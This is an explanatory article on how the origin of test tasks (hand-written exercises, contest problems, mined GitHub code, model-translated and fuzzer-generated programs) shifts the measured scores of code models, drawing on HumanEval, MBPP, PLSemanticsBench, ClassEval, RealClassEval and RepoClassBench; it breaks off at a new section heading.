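# How the choice of test data changes the measured ability of code models

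## What a code benchmark measures and where its tasks come from

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a fixed way of grading the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI models that write, repair or analyse software, and most announcements of new models include the resulting percentages. The choice of tasks can change those percentages a lot. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) tested seven models on writing Python classes, which are bundles of related functions and data. The models passed 84 to 88% of the tests on exercises written by hand for a benchmark, but 25 to 34% on classes from real projects on GitHub, a website that hosts source code.

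Both measurements used the same models, so the gap must come from the tasks or the grading. Determining which requires knowing how people build such a test.

### What the models do

Nearly all current code models are transformers, a kind of neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (short chunks of text, often a word or part of one) and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The software running the network picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. The model generates code and prose in the same way. As Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) point out in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, the network learns the grammar of Python from its training data, so nobody has to program it in.

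Most benchmarks ask a model to write code from a description. Others ask it to repair faulty code, classify code (for example, by whether it contains a security flaw), or predict a program's output without running it. Skill at one task may not carry over to another. The largest models that Austin and colleagues tested in 2021 could write many short programs correctly but generally failed to predict a program's output for a given input.

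### One item, taken apart

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI code model, and HumanEval, the benchmark used to measure it. One HumanEval problem asks the model to write a function called `incr_list`. The specification it receives is the function's opening line, which gives its name and input, and a short English note asking for a list with every element increased by 1, with two worked examples. Many tasks also come with surrounding code, the other functions and files that the answer has to fit into, but this one doesn't because `incr_list` needs nothing beyond Python itself.

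A benchmark's grader determines whether an answer is right. In HumanEval, the grader is a set of unit tests, small programs that call the new function with chosen inputs and check the results. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average. Earlier work often compared the model's text with a reference solution instead, which works badly for code because many different programs do the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs from their model often scored higher than right ones on a standard measure of text overlap with the reference.

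Tests can also misgrade answers. A false accept is a wrong answer that passes, and a false reject is a right answer that fails. HumanEval's handful of tests produce a fair number of false accepts. A later version, HumanEval+, adds about 764 tests per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). Rahman and colleagues cite reductions of 19.3 to 28.9% in models' scores when researchers applied the fuller test suites. False rejects tend to come from tests that require something the specification left out. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks that ask for a spreadsheet file without naming its columns, with tests that fail any answer whose column names differ from the hidden ones.

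### From passes and failures to a score

The last part of a benchmark is the metric. The usual one is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves at the first attempt, where solved means that every test passes. A more general form, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. One could measure it by drawing exactly k answers per problem and looking for a success, but the result would swing a good deal from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and compute for each problem

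pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. The benchmark's score is the average over all problems.

Suppose a model writes 10 answers to a problem and 3 are correct. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 30%, which is c/n. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five answers from the ten and 21 ways to pick five from the seven wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Subtracting the fifth power of the observed failure rate from 1 is simpler and gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, but this method underestimates pass@5 on average.

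The value of k makes a large difference when comparing reports. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Giving partial credit also makes a large difference. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) graded the same answers from one model in two ways. The model passed 10.15% of the tests on average, but it passed every test on only 1.12% of the problems. The class-writing figures from Rahman and colleagues are average shares of tests passed, so they aren't directly comparable with pass@1 scores.

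### Four origins, with blurred edges

Benchmark tasks come from four main sources. Some are written specifically for the benchmark. HumanEval's were, because the model it was built to test had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained more than ten public collections of solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Other tasks come from the contests themselves. APPS consists of 10,000 problems from Codeforces and similar sites, with full statements and tests.

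Mined tasks come from the history of real software. *SWE-bench* (2023) contains 2,294 of them from 12 Python projects. Each task pairs a user's report of a problem with the code change that resolved it. When the benchmark launched, the best model solved 1.96% of the tasks.

Finally, a language model or a fuzzer can generate the tasks. A fuzzer is a much simpler program that produces random but valid code, and engineers normally use it to test compilers. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, built a fuzzer that picks statements at random, lowers the odds of opening another loop or condition as the nesting deepens, and blocks anything the language forbids.

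These labels overlap more than they appear to, because contest solutions can fall under either one. In the same study, the researchers adapted the "Human-Written" set by hand from solutions to problems in HumanEval, MBPP and two contest collections. For the "LLM-Translated" set, a language model rewrote contest solutions from Codeforces in a small version of C.

Benchmarks rarely use mined tasks unchanged. *CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) took functions from real projects but kept only those with fewer than ten references to outside code, had 13 engineers write new descriptions, and added its own tests.

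The most ambiguous term is "synthetic". Rahman and colleagues apply it to exercises that people wrote by hand. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use it for benchmarks that language models generated, as opposed to human-authored ones. Both uses are defensible, since in each case the tasks were made for testing or training and did not arise in real software work. But a claim that models do well on "synthetic" code means little unless the reader knows whether people or models wrote it.

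### HumanEval and MBPP, five years on

HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) appeared within weeks of each other in the summer of 2021, and for several years they were the standard measures of coding ability. HumanEval has 164 problems, some comparable to easy interview questions. MBPP has 974, which Austin and colleagues collected from paid workers with basic knowledge of Python, who wrote a short statement, a solution and three tests for each problem. The median solution is five lines long, and 58 of 100 sampled problems were mathematical, such as finding the volume of a sphere.

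The prompt for each MBPP problem includes its three tests, so a model could write a program that merely reproduces the listed answers. Austin and colleagues checked with extra tests and found that this happened only occasionally. Their best model without further training solved 59.6% of the problems, where a problem counted as solved if any of 80 answers passed. This lenient scoring inflates the result relative to Codex's 28.8% on HumanEval.

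Both benchmarks are now close to useless for ranking the best models. In *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) report that frontier models score at least 95% on each, and they attribute most of the remaining errors to flaws in the datasets. This is called saturation, which Akhtar and colleagues define as the top models' scores being statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow.

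HumanEval's small size makes this worse. The standard error of a score s on n problems is √(s(1 − s)/n), or 1.7 percentage points for a score of 95% on HumanEval's 164 problems. The gap between a model at 95% and another at 98% is therefore smaller than the margin of error, which is about 4 points. Akhtar and colleagues use a stricter formula that treats a test as smaller than it is. They rate 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined as having high or very high saturation.

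A saturated test still provides some information. Michels and colleagues read the scores as evidence that models can now handle short, well-specified, self-contained code, and that seems right. But the scores do not show that models can handle other code. Sharifloo and colleagues ran six models from 2024 and 2025 on several benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on HumanEval, failing 2 of 164 problems, but it failed 109 of 148 in the hard portion of BigCodeBench, whose tasks require many different software libraries.

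### The same model, a different mix

A benchmark score is an average over a particular mix of tasks. Suppose a model solves 95% of self-contained tasks, about what the best models achieve on HumanEval, and 40% of tasks that depend heavily on other code in a project. If 90% of a benchmark's tasks are self-contained, the model scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5%. If only 30% are, the same model scores 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 40 = 56.5%, which is 33 points lower.

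The 40% is invented, but the 30/70 mix is roughly what real projects contain. Yu and colleagues analysed the 100 most popular GitHub projects in each of Java and Python and found that more than 70% of functions rely on something beyond the language and its standard library. *DevEval* (2024) reports 73.8% across 500 projects, while HumanEval has no such functions.

On CoderEval's Java problems, the 2023 version of ChatGPT had a pass@1 of 64.9% for standalone functions and 19.7% for the rest. Standalone functions make up 35% of those problems, so the weighted average should be about 35.5%, which is close to the overall score of 35.4% that Yu and colleagues published.

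The calculation assumes that a model's success rate on each kind of task is the same in every dataset, but CoderEval shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. ChatGPT scored 38.2% on a Java version of HumanEval, where every function is standalone, and 64.9% on CoderEval's standalone Java functions, which come from real projects. Yu and colleagues explain that HumanEval's problems are more algorithmic, while standalone code in real projects often does something as simple as converting an integer to text. PanGu-Coder, a much smaller model, also did better on CoderEval's Java problems as a whole (25.4%) than on HumanEval's (8.2%). Code from real projects is therefore not always harder, and differences in the mix of tasks don't explain every gap between benchmark scores.

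### Five questions to ask of any gap

A difference between a model's scores on two datasets may come from the difficulty of the tasks, the model's familiarity with the material, leaked answers in the training data, the amount of context the model received, or the grading method.

The size and shape of a task's reference solution are a poor guide to how hard the task is for a model. Sharifloo and colleagues counted the lines and branches in the reference solutions of four benchmarks. These counts clearly tracked failure only on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, and even there the best single measure explained about a third of the variation. On HumanEval and MBPP, the counts explained almost none of it.

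A model may do well on problems that resemble its training data and do worse when the mix of cases shifts away from that data, a change researchers call distribution shift. Resemblance to a familiar problem can also mislead a model. One HumanEval problem asks whether a string of brackets contains a nested pair, and all six models in the study by Sharifloo and colleagues failed it, treating it as the textbook exercise of checking that brackets balance.

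Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall an answer it could not have worked out. HumanEval's makers wrote its problems by hand, which protected the first measurement, but they then published the problems on GitHub, where the developers of later models gather training data. It is hard to say how much contamination contributes to today's near-perfect scores. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that benchmarks with private test data saturate more slowly than public ones, which suggests that contamination is not the only cause, although their sample included only four private benchmarks.

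The effect of context is easy to overlook because a low score doesn't show whether the model lacked ability or information. In the CoderEval experiments, the model saw a function's name, inputs and description, but none of the project code the function was supposed to use. Some of the 45-point gap between ChatGPT's two Java scores must come from having to guess names in code it had never seen.

When a benchmark's questions and grading change together, it is hard to tell how much each affected the score. Austin and colleagues edited part of MBPP by hand because some problems were vague, took inputs in odd forms, or had tests that did not match the description. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, their model's score rose from 63% to 79%. The edits changed the wording, the required inputs and some of the tests, so it is impossible to tell from the two scores alone how many of the 16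 points came from clearer questions and how many from fairer grading.

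## Predicting a program's result: human-written, machine-translated and randomly generated programs

PLSemanticsBench, a benchmark that Thimmaiah and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether a model can work out what a program does. In its main task, a model is given a complete program and must predict the values its variables hold when it finishes. An interpreter, software that executes code step by step, supplies the right answer. The benchmark uses the same question and grading for three sets of programs, which differ only in where they came from.

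### Three ways to get a program

All the programs use a small subset of the language C that has whole numbers, true-or-false values, if-else choices and while loops, but no functions or lists.

The human-written set has 162 programs. Thimmaiah and colleagues took C++ solutions to problems from HumanEval, MBPP, the contest site LeetCode and the contest collection CodeContests, and rewrote them by hand. For example, in a solution to an MBPP problem about summing the even numbers between two limits, they removed the function around the code, turned its for loop into a while loop, and set the limits to 3 and 8, taken from one of the problem's public tests. A model that follows the loop correctly will give the final value of `sum` as 18 (4 + 6 + 8).

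For the translated set, a language model (Qwen2.5-Instruct 32B) converted contest solutions from Codeforces into the small language. The researchers kept 165 translations that ran and finished normally. A translation that fails to solve the contest problem can still be a fair test item, because the correct answer is whatever the interpreter produces when it runs the translation. The underlying algorithms still come from people.

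The last 165 programs come from a fuzzer, a random program generator that produces combinations of code no person would think to write. It declares 5 to 10 variables and gives each one a random formula. It then picks statements at random, with a 40% chance of an assignment, 30% of a while loop, 20% of an if-else statement and 10% of a command that leaves a loop, skips to its next iteration or stops the program. Each loop or condition opens a block of one to three more statements, chosen the same way. Beyond five levels of nesting, new loops and conditions become rarer, and the maximum depth is ten. Random loops could easily run forever, so the fuzzer gives each one its own counter and limit.

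A typical line in the result is `T = ((((3 + K) + 1) - 3) + (8 / 8));`, which is legal but has no purpose.

### Origin and size change together

The table gives the share of programs for which each model predicted every variable correctly, along with three measures of the programs themselves.

| Source of the programs | Median lines | Median cyclomatic complexity | Median steps executed | QwQ 32B | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
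|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 19 | 3 | 20 | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Translated by a model | 106 | 9 | 180 | 83% | 96% | 94% |
| Fuzzer | 794 | 100 | 190 | 16% | 51% | 69% |

Cyclomatic complexity is roughly one plus the number of points where a program can take different paths. The sum-of-evens program has one loop and one condition, so it scores 3. The three models are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested eleven models on the human-written set, but ran only these three, which were among the best, on the other two sets.

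In these runs, the prompt also contained the language's rules, written in the notation of the K framework, which builds interpreters from such rules. The rules match ordinary C, so a model that knows C hardly needs them. Leaving them out changed the scores by at most 7 points and did not change the order of the three sets.

The programs in the table get longer and more tangled from one row to the next, so the table doesn't show that random code is the hardest because of its origin. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study that reuses the programs, shows that the human-written and fuzzed sets don't overlap in length. The longest human-written program has 80 lines and the shortest fuzzed one has 85, so no human-written program can be compared fairly with a fuzzed one. The translated programs, with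 8 to 597 lines, overlap with both sets.

Run length doesn't seem to explain why fuzzed programs are harder than translated ones. The median translated program executes 180 steps and the median fuzzed program 190. Fuzzed programs execute so few steps because most of their code never runs, so a model has to find the short path that does run among hundreds of irrelevant lines.

The step count probably understates the work in fuzzed programs, though. The median fuzzed program makes 86 assignments in 190 steps, or about two steps per assignment. A six-term formula would take more than two steps if every operation counted as one, so each step in a fuzzed program may involve more arithmetic.

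### What the regression found

Thimmaiah and colleagues also used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once, to find which features of a program predict a wrong answer. They analysed each model and each set of programs separately. They reported changes in the odds of a correct answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Each figure compares a program at the 25th percentile for a feature with one at the 75th, while the other features stay fixed.

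On human-written programs, the strongest predictor of whether nearly every model answered correctly was the nesting depth of the loops that ran. With the K rules in the prompt, deeper nesting lowered the odds of a correct answer by 26 to 39%. These figures come from the weaker models, since the best ones made too few mistakes to analyse. On machine-translated programs, only QwQ 32B failed often enough to analyse, and program size had the largest effect, lowering the odds by 27%. On randomly generated programs, the number of assignments executed had the largest effect, lowering the odds by 30% for QwQ, 31% for GPT-5-mini and 21% for Gemini.

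These effects are smaller than they sound. Gemini solved 69% of the fuzzed programs, which is odds of 69 to 31. Reducing those odds by 21% gives a success rate of about 64%, a drop of 5 points. By comparison, Gemini's success rate was 25 points lower on the fuzzed programs than on the translated ones. But the features tend to rise together, so the analysis attributes only part of their shared effect to each one, and fuzzed programs exceed translated ones on nearly all of them.

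The regression shows that complexity hurts accuracy within a set, but the researchers never pooled the sets, so it can't show whether a fuzzed program would still be harder than a human-written program of the same size.

### Short random programs

Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on that point in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, using short random programs of 4 to 24 lines. They had GPT-4o write 112 everyday list functions, such as sorting and searching, then built 100 random programs by combining simple list operations and converting the result to Python. The models had to predict the output of every program in both sets for three inputs.

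DeepSeek-Coder 33B, a model from late 2023, was right 92% of the time on the everyday functions and 46% of the time on the random programs. Unfamiliar code was harder for this model, and length alone doesn't explain the gap. Its accuracy stayed high on everyday functions of any length but fell quickly as the random programs got longer.

The gap between scores on the everyday functions and the random programs had nearly disappeared in the reasoning models of early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 100% on the everyday functions and 98.7% on the random programs, and QwQ 32B scored 100% and 98.1%.

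QwQ 32B is the most informative case because it appears in both studies. It predicted the results of short random programs almost perfectly but scored only 16% on the long ones in PLSemanticsBench. The comparison is rough, because one study used Python lists and a single output while the other used C-like arithmetic and many variables. Even so, randomness alone can't explain the low score. Size and complexity, perhaps made worse by unfamiliarity, are a much more likely cause, and the programs' origin is largely a proxy for them in this case.

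### Strict grading widens the gap

PLSemanticsBench counts a program as solved only if the model gets every variable right, and fuzzed programs have many variables. One example from Thimmaiah and colleagues has 47, of which 39 are loop counters.

The researchers also calculated the average share of variables each model got right. On fuzzed programs, this was 70% for QwQ, 82% for GPT-5-mini and 94% for Gemini, compared with 99 to 100% on human-written ones. By this measure, Gemini's gap between the two sets shrinks from 31 points to 6. Even in the fuzzed programs it failed, Gemini must have got about four fifths of the variables right on average.

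The more lenient score, the share of variables predicted correctly, is also flawed. In the printed example, every loop counter starts at −1 and keeps that value if its loop never runs, so a model can get many variables right by copying their starting values. The size of the gap depends on what the prediction is for. The strict score suits someone who needs the complete final state, while the share of correct variables better shows how far off a wrong prediction was.

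Changing the question can also make an easy set of programs hard. Thimmaiah and colleagues asked the models to list every step of the execution, with the rule behind it and the values at that point. Gemini, which had correctly predicted the final values of all the human-written programs, produced a fully correct list for only 25% of them.

### When plus means minus

A model may predict a program's output by recognising the program instead of working through it. Yang and colleagues tested for this by changing each program's output with one small edit, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". On the everyday list functions, DeepSeek-Coder 33B's accuracy fell from 92% to 37%. In 54% of cases, excluding true-or-false outputs, it gave the unedited function's output. Such edits made no difference on random programs, where the model had no familiar original to recall. They made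 almost no difference to o3-mini's accuracy on either set.

Thimmaiah and colleagues took a different approach and changed the meaning of the language's symbols. Consider this line, where `a` is 10 and `b` is 3:

`x = (a + b);`

Under the ordinary rules, `x` becomes 13. In the operator-swap test, the prompt defines + as subtraction and − as addition, so the right answer is 7. A model that answers 13 has used the symbol's usual meaning instead of the one defined in the prompt. The test also swaps multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". The situation is somewhat realistic, because several real languages let programmers redefine +.

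A model could also fail because the rules are hard to read, or because any change of symbols confuses it. To check the first possibility, the researchers asked multiple-choice questions that matched formal rules to plain descriptions, and most models scored close to the maximum. To check the second, they ran another version of the test that replaced the usual symbols with letters from an ancient alphabet, which have no familiar meaning to override.

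On human-written programs with the K rules, swapping the operators lowered o3-mini's score from 100% to 41%, while the ancient letters lowered it only to 84%. GPT-5-mini fell from 99% to 79% with swapped operators and 94% with the letters. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 88% to 2% with swapped operators and 58% with the letters. Most models' scores fell far more when a familiar symbol had the wrong meaning than when the symbol was one they had never seen in code. Scores also depended on how the rules were written. QwQ 32B scored 71% on the swap test with the K rules but 7% with a notation that breaks each calculation into smaller steps.

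On the human-written programs, swapping the rules lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only from 100% to 97%. On fuzzed programs, the same swap lowered it from 69% to 26%. Testing only on the human-written set would suggest that the model follows whatever rules it receives. It evidently doesn't on long programs, so the choice of programs affects the conclusion about rule-following as well as the score.

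### Finding one broken rule

Fuzzed programs might be hard for models only because the answer is so long. Marinov and colleagues used a task with a short answer, in which the model predicts whether a program will run successfully and, if not, which rule of the language it breaks. This is a simplified form of predicting an exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, which indicates success or failure.

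The test set contains 491 of the 492 PLSemanticsBench programs and five broken versions of each, 2,455 in total. One program was left out because it was too long for some models. Of the five broken versions, one divides by zero, another takes the remainder after dividing by zero, and a third uses an undeclared variable. The other two contain a `break` or `continue` command outside a loop, where it isn't allowed. Only one program in six is valid, so a model that always predicts success would score about 17%.

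The researchers tested only models with downloadable weights, from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Ministral families. The best three were DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, Ministral 3 14B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the last two of which were instructed to reason step by step. Their accuracy was 2.9, 8.7 and 8.6 points lower on translated programs than on human-written ones, and 19, 24.8 and 33.3 points lower on randomly generated programs than on human-written ones.

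Those falls are averages over two rule notations and three versions of the symbols (ordinary, swapped and new). The differences are smaller with the ordinary symbols and K rules, where DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 99% on human-written programs, 98% on translated ones and 89% on fuzzed ones. Shortening the answer removed much of the difficulty of the fuzzed set, but not all of it. Program size may explain the rest, since one bad line is harder to find among 800 than among 20.

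Some of the remaining gap may also come from the grading. Marinov and colleagues took the correct verdicts from the record of which error they had inserted, which works only if the faulty line runs. If it doesn't, the program finishes normally, and a model that correctly predicts success is marked wrong. This risk is highest for fuzzed programs, which have the most unexecuted code. Models also lose some marks on every set because the grading requires the exact rule number. In one case, DeepSeek-Qwen spotted a remainder operation with a zero divisor but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23.

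On human-written programs in this study, the median loss was 19 points with swapped operators and 32 points with new symbols, the reverse of the pattern in PLSemanticsBench. The choice of errors probably explains the difference. Two of the five errors depend on recognising `break` and `continue`, which the new symbols replace but the operator swap leaves unchanged. The models had particular trouble with those two errors when the keywords were replaced.

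### Artificial and hard

In both studies, the most artificial programs were the hardest. Rahman and colleagues found the opposite pattern for class writing, so it is hard to predict a program's difficulty from how artificial it is.

The makers' aims are a better guide to a program's difficulty than whether a person or a machine wrote it. People who write exercises usually want them short and clear. Thimmaiah and colleagues set their fuzzer to keep nesting loops and conditions at the full rate until they were five deep, and the resulting programs were hard to follow. With gentler settings, a random generator produces easy programs. Models had near-perfect scores on the short ones that Yang and colleagues generated.

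A low score on the fuzzed set is also weak evidence of how well a model would read an 800-line file from a real project. Such files normally have descriptive names, code split into functions, and calculations whose purpose helps a reader guess what comes next. The fuzzed programs have none of these features, and no set in either study contains code from a real project.

The scores are also dated. The strongest models in PLSemanticsBench, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are from 2025, and the exit-code study tested no closed models. Neither study tested any version of Claude or the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Newer models may do much better on the fuzzed programs, since scores on them ranged from 16% to 69% even among models released in 2025.

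## Writing a Python class: hand-made exercises and classes from GitHub

In the class-writing study by Rahman and colleagues, models scored 50 to 60 points lower on classes from GitHub than on hand-made exercises. Some of that gap is probably due to information the models weren't given, and some may be due to the tests.

### Two sets of classes

The hand-made set is ClassEval, which Xueying Du and colleagues published in 2023. According to *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (2025), its 100 classes took about 500 hours of work, and each has 33.1 tests on average. *Evaluation of the Programming Skills of Large Language Models* (2024) lists personnel management, banking and chat systems among the topics. The methods of a class (the functions that belong to it) often call each other, but the classes are not part of a larger project and need no code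 from one.

The real set, RealClassEval, has 400 classes. Half come from CodeSearchNet, a 2019 collection of GitHub code that many developers have used to train models. The other half come from projects created after 31 March 2025, too late to be in the models' training data. Rahman and colleagues kept only projects with a software licence, at least 10 stars and at least 50 commits (saved changes), and dropped tutorials. They also left out classes with complicated dependencies, so the sample is probably simpler than real code in general.

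For each class, the model received a skeleton containing the class's name, the names and inputs of its methods, and any docstrings (short descriptions that programmers write inside the code). The prompt included an instruction to fill in the rest without explaining it. The seven models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick, Codestral and Qwen 2.5 Coder.

The researchers used a program called Pynguin to write tests automatically, because getting hundreds of old projects to run their own tests would have taken too long. Pynguin tries many inputs on the original code to find ones that reach new parts of it. The researchers gave it up to three minutes per class. A class's score is the share of its tests that the model's version passes, which is more lenient than pass@1.

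The models passed 83.6 to 88.3% of the tests on ClassEval and 24.6 to 33.6% on the real classes. These ranges appear to count every test equally, which gives more weight to classes with many tests. When every class counts equally, the gap between ClassEval and the real classes is 44 to 61 percentage points, depending on the model and on which half of the real set is used.

### Seen and unseen classes

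The models did no better on the classes they had probably seen in training. For six of the seven models, the difference between scores on seen and unseen classes was not statistically significant. The seventh, GPT-OSS, scored 9 points higher on the unseen classes. The unseen classes were longer on average, at 188 lines against 74, so they don't seem to have been an easier sample that hid a benefit from familiarity.

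The "seen" label is imprecise, though. CodeSearchNet holds individual functions with their comments, so a model trained on it would have trained on a class's methods separately, not on the whole class. The model may have trained on the whole class from elsewhere on GitHub, but Rahman and colleagues can't confirm that, or even that any of the seven models trained on CodeSearchNet. The "unseen" label is also temporary, since models trained in 2026 may have trained on projects from the spring of 2025.

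This comparison also doesn't test whether the models saw ClassEval solutions in training. ClassEval has been public since 2023, before the training cutoffs that Rahman and colleagues list for six of the models (Codestral's is unknown). Leaked solutions could have raised the ClassEval scores without affecting the scores on either half of the real set.

### What a skeleton leaves out

One of the real classes comes from an add-on for Django, a framework for building websites. The skeleton contains the class name, `SubdomainMiddleware`, and two empty methods, `get_domain_for_request` and `process_request`, which both take a visitor's page request as input. According to the docstrings, the first method returns the domain used to identify the subdomain, and the second adds a `subdomain` attribute to the request. In the original, the first method is a single line, `return get_domain()`, which calls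 a function from elsewhere in the project that appears in neither the skeleton nor the docstrings. A model or a human programmer with only the skeleton would have to guess how to get the domain. A model could reasonably take it from the website's settings or from the request itself, and its code would then behave differently from the original.

ClassEval's skeletons give models more information, including the import lines and the constructor, the method that sets up a new object and names its data fields. Rahman and colleagues say their skeletons keep only signatures and docstrings. If they also removed the constructors' contents, a model had to guess field names that the tests might use.

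The errors fit this explanation. The table gives the main types as a share of all failures in each set.

| Error | What it means | ClassEval | Real, likely seen | Real, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssertionError | The code ran, but a result differed from the expected one | 71.8% | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| AttributeError | An object lacks a field or method that the code or test tried to use | 2.1% | 49.4% | 45.7% |
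| TypeError | A value has the wrong type, or a call has the wrong inputs | 2.3% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| NameError | The code uses a name that doesn't exist | 14.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

On ClassEval, most failures were wrong results. On the real classes, about 70% were attribute or type errors, as one would expect if models had to guess at code they weren't given. Rahman and colleagues emphasized another cause more, a poor grasp of how objects and types work together. Both causes would produce the same errors, so we can't distinguish them using the table.

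Better documentation hardly helped. The researchers tested each real class with all its docstrings, with a random selection of them, and with none. Removing every docstring lowered the models' scores by 0.4 to 3.1 points, and none of these drops was statistically significant. In 87% of cases, the score for a class didn't change at all. Most of the results evidently depended on something else, possibly the missing project code or details that the tests checked but the docstrings didn't cover.

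Rahman and colleagues also tried retrieval, which means searching for relevant material and adding it to the prompt. For each unseen class, they added the full code of the two most similar classes from the older set. With partial docstrings, five of the seven models gained 4 to 7 points, while GPT-5 gained nothing. With full docstrings, no model improved significantly. The added classes came from other projects, so they could illustrate typical code but could not supply a missing function like `get_domain`. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how access to a class's own project would affect the results.

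### Tests written by a program

Pynguin generates tests from what the original code does, not what its author intended, so the tests may check details that no user of the class would care about. Rahman and colleagues read a random selection of the tests and found that those for real classes often checked detailed type information, while ClassEval's mostly compared numbers or dictionaries. A type check could falsely reject a correct class that returns a slightly different type.

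The researchers examined the tests of 78 real classes more closely. Of these, 69 had at least one test that explicitly checked a result. The other nine had only tests that pass when a call ends in an error. The researchers did not measure whether the explicit checks matched the purpose of the class or how many bugs those checks would catch.

Test coverage has the opposite effect on the scores. Pynguin's tests reached 93.2% of the branches (the alternative paths through the code) in ClassEval, but only 58.7% in the real classes. Mistakes in the other 41% would go unnoticed, so the tests probably accept incorrect code more often on the real classes and inflate their scores. Nobody has measured the size of either error, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than the reported one.

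It is also unclear whether the two sets had the same kind of tests. Rahman and colleagues write that Pynguin generated all of them, but they also report that ClassEval had more tests, with simple equality checks, which would fit the tests its makers wrote by hand. If ClassEval's tests were hand-written and those for the GitHub classes were generated, that difference could explain some of the gap.

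### The authors' own checks

Rahman and colleagues used regression to check two possible explanations for the gap. The first was missing dependencies, which they tested using coupling, a measure of how much a class depends on other classes. If missing dependencies caused the gap, it should nearly disappear among classes with little coupling, but it didn't. On the regression's scale, the penalty for coming from a real project was 0.86 to 0.90 among classes with little coupling and 0.95 to 1.10 among the others.

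This is the best evidence that missing context doesn't explain everything, but it depends on coupling being a good measure of how much context the model lacked. Coupling usually counts links to other classes, so it might not include a call to a stand-alone function like `get_domain`. In their main regression, the researchers also calculated coupling from the code that the models wrote. If they used those values to sort the classes, a class would look independent whenever the model's code left out its dependencies.

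The second check added branch coverage to the regression. This reduced the penalty by only 3 to 4%, so uneven coverage is unlikely to be the main cause. The tests could still be unfair, because a test can reach every branch and also require an irrelevant detail.

Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that neither check can rule out the effect of missing project code, since no model saw any. They think the missing code probably explains part of the gap and that tools with access to the project may do better. Yet they also advise companies to expect pass rates of 25 to 34% when models write real classes, which makes sense only for tools that can't read the project.

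### Giving the model the project

*Class-Level Code Generation from Natural Language Using Iterative, Tool-Enhanced Reasoning over Repository* (Deshpande, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the surrounding project helps a model write a class. Its benchmark, RepoClassBench, has 287 classes from real projects in Python, Java and C#, all of which use other code from the same project. The model receives a detailed description, which GPT-4 wrote from the original class, and the benchmark grades the result with the project's own tests. The table shows GPT-4's pass@1 with different kinds of help.

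| Help beyond the description | Python | Java | C# |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Test results, with a chance to revise | 8.4% | 18.6% | 2.5% |
| Similar code from the project | 23.5% | 54.7% | 2.0% |
| Tools for searching the project, plus test results | 29.4% | 77.6% | 33.1% |

GPT-4 almost never succeeded with only the description, and adding test results alone didn't help much because the model still lacked the code it needed. Similar code from the project helped a lot in both Python and Java. Some of it came from classes closely related to the missing one, which the model could adapt. When Deshpande and colleagues removed those related classes in a Java experiment with GPT-3.5, the score with similar code fell from 41% to 24%. The score with search tools fell less, from 55% to 47%, because the tools let the model look up the exact definitions it needed.

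The benchmark may exaggerate how much the search tools help in Python, because the researchers changed the capitalisation of names throughout the code, turning `encode` into `eNcoDe`, for example. They did this to stop GPT-4 from reproducing old projects from memory, but nobody could guess such names without seeing the project. The benefit doesn't depend on the altered names, though. One of the Python projects, Litestar, was too new for GPT-4's training data, so its names didn't need changing, and GPT-4 still scored 2.4% on it with the description alone and 44.7% with the search tools.

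Rahman and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same benchmark. They cite a "baseline" of 24 to 34% on its Python classes, similar to their own result, and suggest that richer descriptions and project context may not solve the main problem. They call this suggestive, not conclusive, but the comparison is misleading because scores in that range came from methods that already used project code. Measured by the share of tests passed, as in RealClassEval, GPT-4 scored 3.1% without project code, 26.8% with similar code and 35.7% with the search tools.

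Even with the search tools, GPT-4 failed most of the Python classes. Size may be one reason, since the Python classes have about nine methods each, compared with three for the Java classes, and longer Java classes scored clearly lower.

### Long classes that need no project

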